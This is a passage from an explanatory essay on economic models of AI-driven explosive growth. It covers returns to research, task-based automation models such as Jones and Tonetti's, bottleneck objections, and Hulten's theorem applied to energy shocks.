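Davidson then imagines robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Higher output allows more robots to be built, so the supply of labour rises with output again, as it did before 1880. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines and buildings are accumulable today, but human workers are not. Davidson's robots would be an accumulable substitute for workers, including researchers.

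Suppose that output, Y, depends on ideas, A, and on the stock of everything output can buy, K, which includes robots and computers:

Y = A × K^β

The exponent β (beta) measures how much output responds to K alone. Suppose too that society always spends the same fractions of output on K and on research. If output grows at a steady rate g, then K and research effort also grow at g, and ideas grow at r × g. Output then has to grow at (r + β) × g, which equals g only if r + β is exactly 1. If the sum is smaller, growth fades unless something else, such as population, keeps rising. If it is larger, growth cannot stay constant and speeds up. The condition for explosive growth is therefore:

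λ ÷ (1 − φ) + β > 1

The table shows how the loop works when r is one third. In each case, output happens to double once, and society spends the extra output on machines and research in the usual proportions. The last column gives the factor by which output then rises in each of the next three rounds, once research has had its full effect.

| Who does the work | β | r + β | Factor in each later round |
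|---|---|---|---|
| People do all research and 60% of production | 0.4 | 0.4, as extra output buys no researchers | 1.32, 1.12, 1.05 |
| Machines do all research, people 60% of production | 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.66, 1.45, 1.31 |
| Machines do everything, but land takes 20% of income | 0.8 | 1.13 | 2.19, 2.44, 2.74 |
| Machines do everything, and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 1.33 | 2.52, 3.43, 5.17 |

Automating research alone is not enough at these values, because human workers in production still limit how much extra ideas can raise output. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research speeds up the transformation but may not produce it on its own, whereas fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

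If machines do everything, copying every factory along with its robots doubles output, so β is 1. Any positive return to research then satisfies the condition, no matter how much harder it gets to find ideas, as long as φ is below 1. With φ = −2, each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research. But in the model's long run, the fully automated economy's output rises sixteenfold over the same doubling, so it can pay for sixteen times as much research, twice what steady growth requires.

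The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast growth is at the start. In the same economy, each doubling of output takes 84 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes ten years, the next two take 8.4 and 7.1 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years, which is how output becomes infinite at a finite date in such models. Growth would not pass 30 percent a year until about 47 years had gone by.

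Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish this case from one in which growth keeps rising but output stays finite at every date. The finite case arises when machines do all production and technology independently improves at a steady pace. Davidson uses "explosive" differently, to mean that gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grows more than 30 percent a year.

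Aghion and colleagues also show that growth can explode without full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, machines only need to do a large enough share of production and research. With r at one third and equal shares in both, that means more than 75 percent of tasks. Jones has since marked a faulty step in the printed proof and credited Trammell with a correct one, so the condition still holds. But if tasks are complements, as the elasticity of 0.5 in Korinek, Jones and colleagues implies, the few tasks not yet automated limit output, and growth explodes in this model only with full automation.

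### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They treated economic growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort yields. Effort has risen for decades while growth has not, so research productivity must have fallen. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept rising by about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming, medicine and individual firms, and calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

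In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take an estimate of r = 0.32 for the American economy from this work. At that value, explosive growth requires β above 0.68. Jones's own figures give a similar return. American research employment grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002, and business TFP grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003, about a third as fast.

The chip data also show why falling research productivity does not rule out explosive growth. Each percentage gain in transistor counts took far more researchers than before. Still, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, transistor counts grew about five times as fast, so r for chips was about 5.

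Guzey, Rischel and colleagues dispute the evidence in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, arguing that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience and that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

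Guzey and colleagues also find that the definition of research productivity changes between case studies. For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors counted years of life saved instead of percentage gains in life expectancy, because life expectancy had risen in a straight line. They kept percentages for crop yields, which had also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity would still have fallen, by a factor of 1.9, if measured by percentage gains in life expectancy, but would have risen by a factor of 1.2 under a logarithmic definition.

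This is a serious objection to the popular claim that good ideas are running out, but a much weaker objection to the growth models. In them, output rises in proportion to A, so percentage changes in A are what matter, and r is the ratio of two growth rates, which can be calculated without counting ideas. If each researcher added a fixed amount to TFP, φ would be 0 and r would be 1, three times the measured ratio.

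Two other criticisms from Guzey and colleagues bear more directly on the 0.32. The case studies follow single technologies, and a narrow field can run out of ideas even if research as a whole does not. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. Bloom and his co-authors answer this by using TFP for the whole economy, which Guzey and colleagues consider a very poor measure of innovation. If, as in Jones's breakdown, 0.3 of the 1.3 points of TFP growth came from better use of talent rather than from ideas, r falls to about 0.25, and β must exceed 0.75. The dispute matters most if land or other fixed inputs take a large share of income. If β is 1, even a much lower r satisfies the condition, although growth then accelerates more slowly.

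### What the models predict

Davidson's case depends mostly on the assumption that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research and the introduction of new technology. Under that assumption, he finds explosive growth in a wide range of models with realistic parameter values, including some that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same argument and add one that needs no new ideas at all. In their simplest model, output depends on workers and capital with constant technology, but AI workers count as workers and output can buy them. World output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

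s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the fraction of output that society saves and invests. One estimate puts the computing done by a human brain at 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices that much computing cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough, which is normal for a Western country.

This second argument depends mostly on the cost per AI worker. A higher estimate of the brain's computing, 10^16 operations a second, raises that cost to $150,000. The economy would then have to invest everything it produced, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost with 2023 prices. They expect hardware to become ten to a hundred times cheaper over ten to twenty years, since its price has halved about every two and a half years. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies and the effect of soaring demand on chip prices, and it assumes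 that software as efficient as a brain will exist.

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent depends most on their assumption of full automation within twenty years. Their models, like Davidson's, take automation as an input and calculate growth from it. The research group Epoch AI tried to model automation too in *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online. In *GATE*, investment in chips, data centres and research raises "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More compute for training lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running the trained systems supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks. The extra output pays for more investment, which raises output again.

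The results of Epoch AI's *GATE* depend mostly on its rule for converting compute into a share of tasks automated. Users choose how much compute full automation requires, a number nobody has observed. The simulation also has a single planner who chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption and, in the basic version, knows the future. Real firms do not capture all the benefits of their research and cannot be sure that a larger data centre will pay off, so they would probably invest less. Users can turn on settings that account for both problems. *GATE* holds technology outside AI constant, which lowers growth, and keeps a fixed list of tasks, so no new work appears for people to do.

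The newest of these models divides research into sectors. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the usual test for an explosion within AI research alone is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. In the notation above, this means r above 1 for software, because better software makes the AI researchers themselves more productive. The parallelization constraints in the title could limit this loop, because many AI researchers working side by side may speed up research by less than their number suggests, which corresponds to a low λ.

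Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth can explode even if feedback within software research is too weak to cause it alone. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, with software research fully automated and other sectors just 5 percent automated, output becomes infinite within six years.

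An example shows why 5 percent can matter. If r is 0.8 for software, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually makes software 1.74 times as good. Better software acts like extra researchers, but 1.74 is less than 2, so on its own, this loop fades. Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where r is about 5, and the elasticity between research tasks is 1. Doubling the AI researchers then also improves chips by 19 percent, which lets each AI researcher do more. The combined gain is 1.74 × 1.19, or 2.07 times, which is more than 2, so the loop grows.

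The six-year result depends most on the assumption that software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues also base the strength of the loops on recent trends in AI progress, which depended heavily on rapidly rising investment and may not continue. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, so much of the disagreement is about how fast it will advance.

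### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that these models assume full or nearly full automation. Davidson grants that AI might automate most work without causing explosive growth, for example because people may insist on human carers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a calculation for partial automation. If machines did 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output would rise a hundredfold. This would be a one-time increase, but growth would average over 30 percent a year if the increase took less than about 17 years.

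Their reply is weaker if more tasks stay with people, which might happen if AI systems are too unreliable to work unsupervised. If a quarter of tasks remained human and the elasticity were one third, output would rise only eightfold, or 11 percent a year over twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such values could prevent explosive growth as they define it, but they consider those values pessimistic.

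Aghion and colleagues argue that growth could be limited even under full automation. AI might do research brilliantly and still find few good ideas, since better fishermen do not change "what is in the pond". Natural laws may also limit essential processes. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power plants has improved only modestly and is limited by physics. With β at 1, scarce ideas would slow growth without stopping it, because robots could still build more robots. A physical limit on an essential process is a stronger objection, because building more robots would not remove it.

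Land and energy are the most obvious limits on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the Earth has enough of both for a large expansion. Only about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and they calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They estimate that output could grow a hundredfold before either limit mattered, which would allow explosive growth if the transition took twenty years or less. A hundredfold rise over twenty years averages 26 percent a year, so only the faster years would pass 30 percent.

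With r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's general argument holds as long as fixed inputs take no more than 32 percent of income. It assumes that this share stays constant. If land and energy are complements to everything else, their share rises as they become scarce, and β falls just as the economy speeds up. From how often new bottlenecks have appeared in history, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40 percent chance that one would appear before growth rose tenfold. They settle on a substantially lower figure because current returns to labour and capital are well above their threshold.

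Investment may also be slow, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the rest of the economy grows. They argue that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached 15 percent in individual years, and that 30 percent is only double that peak. China, however, was catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson grants this but adds that individual businesses already grow by 30 percent a year. A business can hire workers and buy machines from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do. China's record is therefore better evidence for fast growth than for growth of 30 percent.

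Governments could also hold AI back. Training the most advanced systems takes so much computing power that regulators can find and restrict it, and courts or hospitals may require human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay growth but not prevent it, because the incentive to evade them would be enormous and training gets cheaper every year. They compare AI with the machinery of the industrial revolution. Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers carried both abroad from the 1780s, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. Davidson adds that one country without the restrictions would be enough for growth to go ahead. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals, so its experience is little evidence of how long rules that protect a government's own citizens, such as those in hospitals, courts and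 schools, would last.

No single objection is decisive, and adding up their probabilities would exaggerate their combined force, because several depend on the same low elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if AI can do most or all tasks, the chance of explosive growth this century is about 50 percent. In 2021, Davidson put the chance at more than one third under a similar condition. He put the chance of such AI arriving in time at more than 30 percent, which made the overall probability more than 10 percent. In the most recent survey of experts on long-run growth that he could find, every respondent was at least 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year to 2100, but the survey showed them growth figures for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

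## The case for task-based growth models: automation speeds growth, and the remaining tasks slow it

Models of explosive growth mostly describe an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. Task-based growth models also cover the decades before that, when machines do some tasks and people do the rest. In these models, automation speeds up growth, and the tasks left to people slow it down. Jones gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. People with desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

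### Machines take over tasks one by one

In the 2019 model of Aghion and colleagues, GDP comes from many tasks. People can do any of them, and machines can do the automated ones. Joseph Zeira's simpler 1998 version had an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. There, a rise in the share of automated tasks permanently raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the work and by 2 percent when they do half. But growth and capital's share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation.

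Aghion and colleagues therefore set σ below 1, so that tasks are complements. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 50 tasks and machines do another 50. If machines take over ten of the human tasks, each of the other 40 gets 2.5 workers instead of 2. Output needs all the tasks, and the human ones are the scarcest, so the extra labour raises output. But the existing machines now do 60 tasks instead of 50, so each task gets less capital. Automation raises output, then, only if capital is plentiful compared with labour.

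When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and labour becomes about 1 ÷ (1 − σ) percent more effective. That is 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and 1.4 percent if σ is 0.3.

Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks. It falls when machines become more plentiful, because the things they make get cheaper and people don't buy enough more to make up for the lower prices. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The gain to labour is worth 2 percent a year, and growth settles at the same rate. Machines eventually do almost every task, yet capital's share of income is only about a third, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

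This matches the historical record well, but only if automation is the sole form of progress. Machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when farmers replaced the plough with the tractor and later added satellite guidance. Aghion and colleagues find that with both kinds of progress, either growth or capital's share will generally rise over time. In one simulation, automation proceeded just fast enough to keep capital's share constant, and growth accelerated for 150 years. In another, 30-year periods with and without automation alternated, and the results looked somewhat like recent American experience, with a high capital share and slow growth.

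The same model also applies to research. A one-time automation of some research tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, since researchers soon become the bottleneck again. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year has the same effect as steadily adding researchers, so ideas can keep growing even if the number of researchers stays constant. But this works only if the stock of machines grows faster than effective research labour. If ideas are the only source of growth and get much harder to find, the economy cannot produce enough machines.

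### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

Jones and Tonetti extend this model and fit it to American data. They let people and machines differ in how productive they are at each task and in how fast they improve. Firms compete and use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and in their model that elasticity is an upper limit for σ. A value this low assumes strong bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67.

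Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, so new technology consists of new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling the soil with a tractor. They chose a fixed list because adding an essential task to an economy whose tasks are complements can reduce output. But the assumption excludes the possibility, which Aghion and colleagues take from earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones.

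In the model, switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $20 to process a batch of invoices. A machine could have done it for $22 last year and can do it for $20 now. The firm buys the machine, but its costs stay the same. The firm saves money later if the machine keeps improving faster than the clerk would have. If the difference is 3.6 percent a year and wages and machine prices don't change, the batch costs about $14 after ten years.

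The share of growth due to automation depends on whether economists count later improvements to the machines. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google account for little of it if economists count only their first year, and for a lot if they count every year since.

The result assumes that machines improve smoothly, so that firms switch exactly when the costs are equal. AI may instead improve in jumps. If a new model cuts the cost of processing the invoices by machine from $22 to $1, a firm that was paying workers $20 a batch saves $19 a batch as soon as it switches. The experiments economists use in task accounting include such jumps, because they compare workers with and without AI at one date.

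### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into a baseline and a gain from machines improving faster than people:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline includes people's own improvement and all other sources of TFP growth, such as better products. In the American private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received 35 percent of income on average.

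To find the baseline, they first use output per worker and labour's share of income to calculate that labour became 2.3 percent more effective each year. They estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and that concentrating people on fewer tasks added 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points. Subtracting that leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people to account for the rest, since 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3.

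Across the five industries they also study, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. A baseline near zero is plausible because the official figures already remove the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the historical rate on the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of TFP growth in retail and software, 57 percent in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers. The calculation assumes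 that research would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace, although inventors might have worked on something else.

These results depend heavily on the 1.7 percent automation rate, which comes from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was asked to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By its estimates, machines did an average of 33 percent of the private business sector's tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Nobody has an independent measure to compare with these numbers. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline explains nearly all TFP growth.

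The results also depend on σ. At 0.1, the gap is 2.2 points and freezing automation removes 57 percent of TFP growth. At 0.5, freezing automation removes 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen. A σ of 0.5 also requires a baseline of −0.9 percent a year, meaning that people or the economy's other sources of productivity got steadily worse for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so economists who prefer σ = 0.5 probably have to reject ChatGPT's automation rate.

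The estimates of the gap are lower limits. They assume that firms first automate tasks that use more labour than average, which is plausible because many tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are easy for machines. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their talk that February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". The 87 percent figure comes from the March 2026 draft.

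### What if AI did some tasks for free?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. The estimate comes from a general formula, which is easiest to derive when σ is 0.5. In that case, 1 ÷ output is a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each group's share of the sum equals its share of spending. Software's share is 2 percent, so if software became unlimited, its term would disappear and the sum would fall to 98 percent of its previous value. Output would then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 percent.

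For other values of σ below 1, the terms are different powers of output, and the gain from making tasks with cost share s infinitely productive is:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The paper estimates that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^0.43, or 1.19, which the paper rounds down to a gain of 18 percent. So unlimited free cognitive work would add less to output than ten years of ordinary growth at 2 percent.

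The formula holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so the people and equipment that AI replaces produce nothing, like the idle drafters. If they could move to the remaining tasks and be just as useful there, those tasks would have 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many inputs as before. Only the remaining tasks limit output, so output would rise by the same factor again. For cognitive work the factor is 1.5, and the total is 1.5 × 1.19 = 1.78, a gain of 78 percent instead of 18. The combined formula is:

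output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Tasks that become free | Cost share | σ | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | +2% | +4% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 0.3 | +19% | +78% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 0.5 | +50% | +125% |
| Cognitive work, larger share | 50% | 0.2 | +19% | +138% |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

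The fourth row corresponds to a calculation in the published version of Jones's essay. According to Conversable Economist, the essay takes cognitive labour to be half of all inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2. A later draft of the Jones and Tonetti paper uses that value, according to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The larger share and the lower σ happen to offset each other.

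Moving the freed inputs matters most when σ is low. If σ were almost zero, free cognitive work would add nothing to output if everyone else's work stayed the same, but 50 percent if the people it replaced could do other work. Moving inputs also accounts for a large difference between bottleneck arguments and the case for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise in output from automating 90 percent of tasks by assuming that all workers move to the remaining 10 percent. If nobody moved, output would rise only tenfold.

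The two columns are best read as short-run and long-run answers. Accountants cannot become electricians in a month, and some never will. If the freed people and equipment were half as useful in their new work, free cognitive work would raise output by 49 percent. Over several decades, when young people can train for different jobs, the higher figures are more realistic. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move to the remaining tasks, so the 18 percent does not indicate what their full model predicts. Neither column includes the new machines people would build with the extra output.

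### Two simulations of the future

In the full model, society spends a fixed fraction of output on research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output and therefore research spending. Ideas get harder to find, and the return to research is one third, a value that Jones and Tonetti base on work by Bloom and his co-authors. People get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, the population grows by 1 percent a year, and investment takes 20 percent of GDP.

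The simulations differ in how fast machines improve. In the business-sector version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the private business sector since 1950. In the computer-sector version, all machines improve 9.5 points faster, as machines have in computer manufacturing.

In the business-sector version, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person ends up 13 percent above its old trend. The paper dates that gap to 2060, although at these growth rates it would take until about 2075 to develop. In the computer-sector version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts with growth twice as fast as the American economy has had, so it shows what would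 follow from a sudden break with the past.

Jones and Tonetti run each version with three assumptions about whether the last tasks can be automated. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the business-sector version, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so data from the next few decades could not show which path the economy is on.

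These numbers have also changed. The January draft had a single simulation, with output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. If AI continues past patterns, growth is slightly faster in Jones's May 2026 slides than in the March draft, for example 2.6 percent instead of 2.5. The change is larger if all machines improve like computers, with growth in 2040 of 13 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

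Despite the slow start, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His example of a slow change is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He adds that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, since an attacker can do a great deal of damage by breaking one essential link, such as the financial system.

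### Why one version explodes and the other does not

Whether growth explodes depends on an index of increasing returns, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi, written as a capital letter). It measures how much a 1 percent rise in output eventually raises output again by paying for research. In the business-sector version it works as follows:

1. Output rises by 1 percent, and so does research spending. The stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of a percent.
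2. Each 1 percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13 percent more productive.
3. In the long run, capital receives about 36.3 percent of income. After firms have automated more tasks and invested in more machines, the gain in machine productivity counts with a weight of 0.363 ÷ 0.637, or 0.57.

The index is therefore (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ÷ 3 = 0.95. Each round of growth leads to a slightly smaller one, so growth would fade without population growth. With it, the model's long-run growth rate is 0.95 × 1 percent ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year. The economy takes well over a century to get near that rate.

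In the computer-sector version, a 1 percent rise in ideas makes machines about 10 percent more productive. The index is 2.06, so each round of growth is about twice as large as the one before, and growth explodes after about 40 years. A simplified single-equation version would explode in 23 years, but in the full model machines must first take over the tasks that hold output back.

The long-run figure of 19 percent is fragile because the index is so close to 1. An index of 0.90 would give 9 percent, 0.97 would give 32 percent, and anything above 1 would give an explosion. Jones and Tonetti also offer a rough way to calculate the index from data:

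Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, this is (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or just under 1. An automation rate of 1.75 percent would bring it to 1. With σ at 0.5, a rate of 1.7 percent would give 1.3. So the data cannot rule out that the economy has been on an explosive path all along, but they suggest that the path would be very slow if machines kept improving at the historical rate.

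### For small changes, the cost-share answer

Over a single year, the model's equation for TFP growth is Hulten's theorem. Switching tasks between people and machines adds nothing, for the same reason that a driver's move to a bakery adds almost nothing. Even over ten years, using Jones and Tonetti's production function with Acemoglu's inputs and σ = 0.3 raises his estimate only from 0.66 to 0.68 percent if workers can move.

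The two methods' predictions diverge over time. Cost shares change when some tasks become much cheaper, machines take over tasks not on the original list, and extra output pays for investment and research. An economist who recalculated the cost shares every year and correctly predicted these changes would get the same growth path as the growth model. In this sense, task accounting is the first step of a task-based growth model, which then repeats that step.

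Capital's share of income was 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in 2000, so a forecast that used the 1950 share and the correct rate of machine improvement would have predicted total TFP growth quite well. But the share stayed stable only because machines kept taking over new tasks. The share going to the tasks machines already did in 1950 would have collapsed. A forecast based on a fixed list of tasks AI can do today therefore leaves out the process that, on these estimates, produced most of past TFP growth.

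### The objection that automation is too slow

The main criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that their automation rate comes from the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor thinks the main issue is the speed of automation. Bottlenecks limit growth in the model because people improve slowly, so σ matters much less once machines can do every essential task. On this view, AI became able to learn general skills about a decade ago, but it has not yet spread far enough to affect the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry.

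As evidence, Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks AI can complete has steadily increased. The post predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

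The model supports part of this argument. If machines took over 95 percent of the remaining human tasks within ten years, the people left would be about 70 times as effective at σ = 0.3. That would more than suffice for growth of 30 percent a year if there were enough machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, likewise contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with that of Davidson and colleagues, in which automation can be fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

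But that pace would require machines to take over about 26 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly 15 times the historical rate and 6 times the rate in computer manufacturing. Progress on tasks that people do at a computer is weak evidence of progress on physical work, which needs robots that firms have yet to build in large numbers. In the model, firms can spend only a fifth of output on new machines, so even very capable robots would take time to spread.

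The critics are still right that neither simulation uses any data on how fast AI is taking over tasks. One extrapolates from the whole economy's past rate of automation, and the other from the past rate of an industry that automated quickly before modern AI. How fast AI is taking over tasks is also easier to settle than the value of σ. If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, as ChatGPT estimated, they would still do about 17 percent after five years at the historical rate, 15 percent at the computer industry's rate and 4 percent at the rate the critics' forecast requires.

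## Energy: when a small cost share misleads

An economy can spend little on something and still depend on it heavily, as with electricity. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) compares electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so by Hulten's theorem an equal fall in productivity at either should do the same damage. That is hard to believe for a large fall, because Walmart's customers could go to other shops if it closed, whereas a shutdown of the power stations would close those shops too, along with most factories.

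Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, quotes the economist Larry Summers making the same point in a 2013 speech. Cost shares imply that a country that lost 80 percent of its electricity would lose only about 3 percent of its output. Summers thought there would not be much of an economy left. His conclusion holds if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is low. If all other inputs stay the same, losing 80 percent of an input with a 4 percent cost share cuts output by 14 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 71 percent at σ = 0.1.

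Baqaee and Farhi also simulate shocks to American industries. Oil and gas extraction has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large fall in its productivity does much more harm. Almost every industry uses oil, and few can replace it quickly. Oil extraction also buys little from other industries, so sending it more supplies cannot raise its output.

### Averaging the share before and after

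Hulten's theorem fails for large changes because the share itself changes. When an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises by more than its use falls, so it takes a larger share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by averaging:

change in log output ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × change in log productivity

For changes of a few percent, a change in the logarithm is almost the same as a percentage change. A large shock is equivalent to a series of tiny ones, and Hulten's theorem holds for each, using the share at that moment. If the share moves fairly steadily from its old value to its new one, using the average of the two therefore gives nearly the right total.

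How far the share moves depends on σ. In a simple economy where workers can change jobs freely, the rule is:

change in share ≈ (σ − 1) × share × (1 − share) × change in log productivity

If workers cannot move, the factor σ − 1 becomes 1 − 1/σ. This doubles the change in the share at σ = 0.5, where the factor goes from −0.5 to −1, and multiplies it by ten at σ = 0.1, where the factor goes from −0.9 to −9. At σ = 1 both factors are zero, so the share never changes and the uncorrected theorem is exact for shocks of any size.

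Baqaee and Farhi apply the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and peaked at $37 in 1980, as the OPEC cartel twice restricted supply and war and revolution disrupted it further. By 1980, world production was about 13 percent below its earlier trend. Crude oil made up 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so the uncorrected theorem gives a loss of world output of 1.8 percent of 13 percent, or 0.23 percent. By 1979 the share had reached 7.6 percent. The correction uses the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, which gives a loss of 0.61 percent.

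The 13 percent is a rough estimate, but the correction multiplies the loss by 2.6 whatever the size of the shock. The greater difficulty is that the formula requires the cost share after the shock. That share is known for past shocks, but forecasters have to predict it, which requires a value for σ.

### The German gas cut-off

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of economists that included Baqaee made such a forecast for Germany, which was buying 55 percent of its gas from Russia. They predicted that losing the Russian gas would leave German GDP 1 to 3 percent lower after a year than it would otherwise have been. Their highest calculated figure was 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to 3 to allow for effects they had left out.

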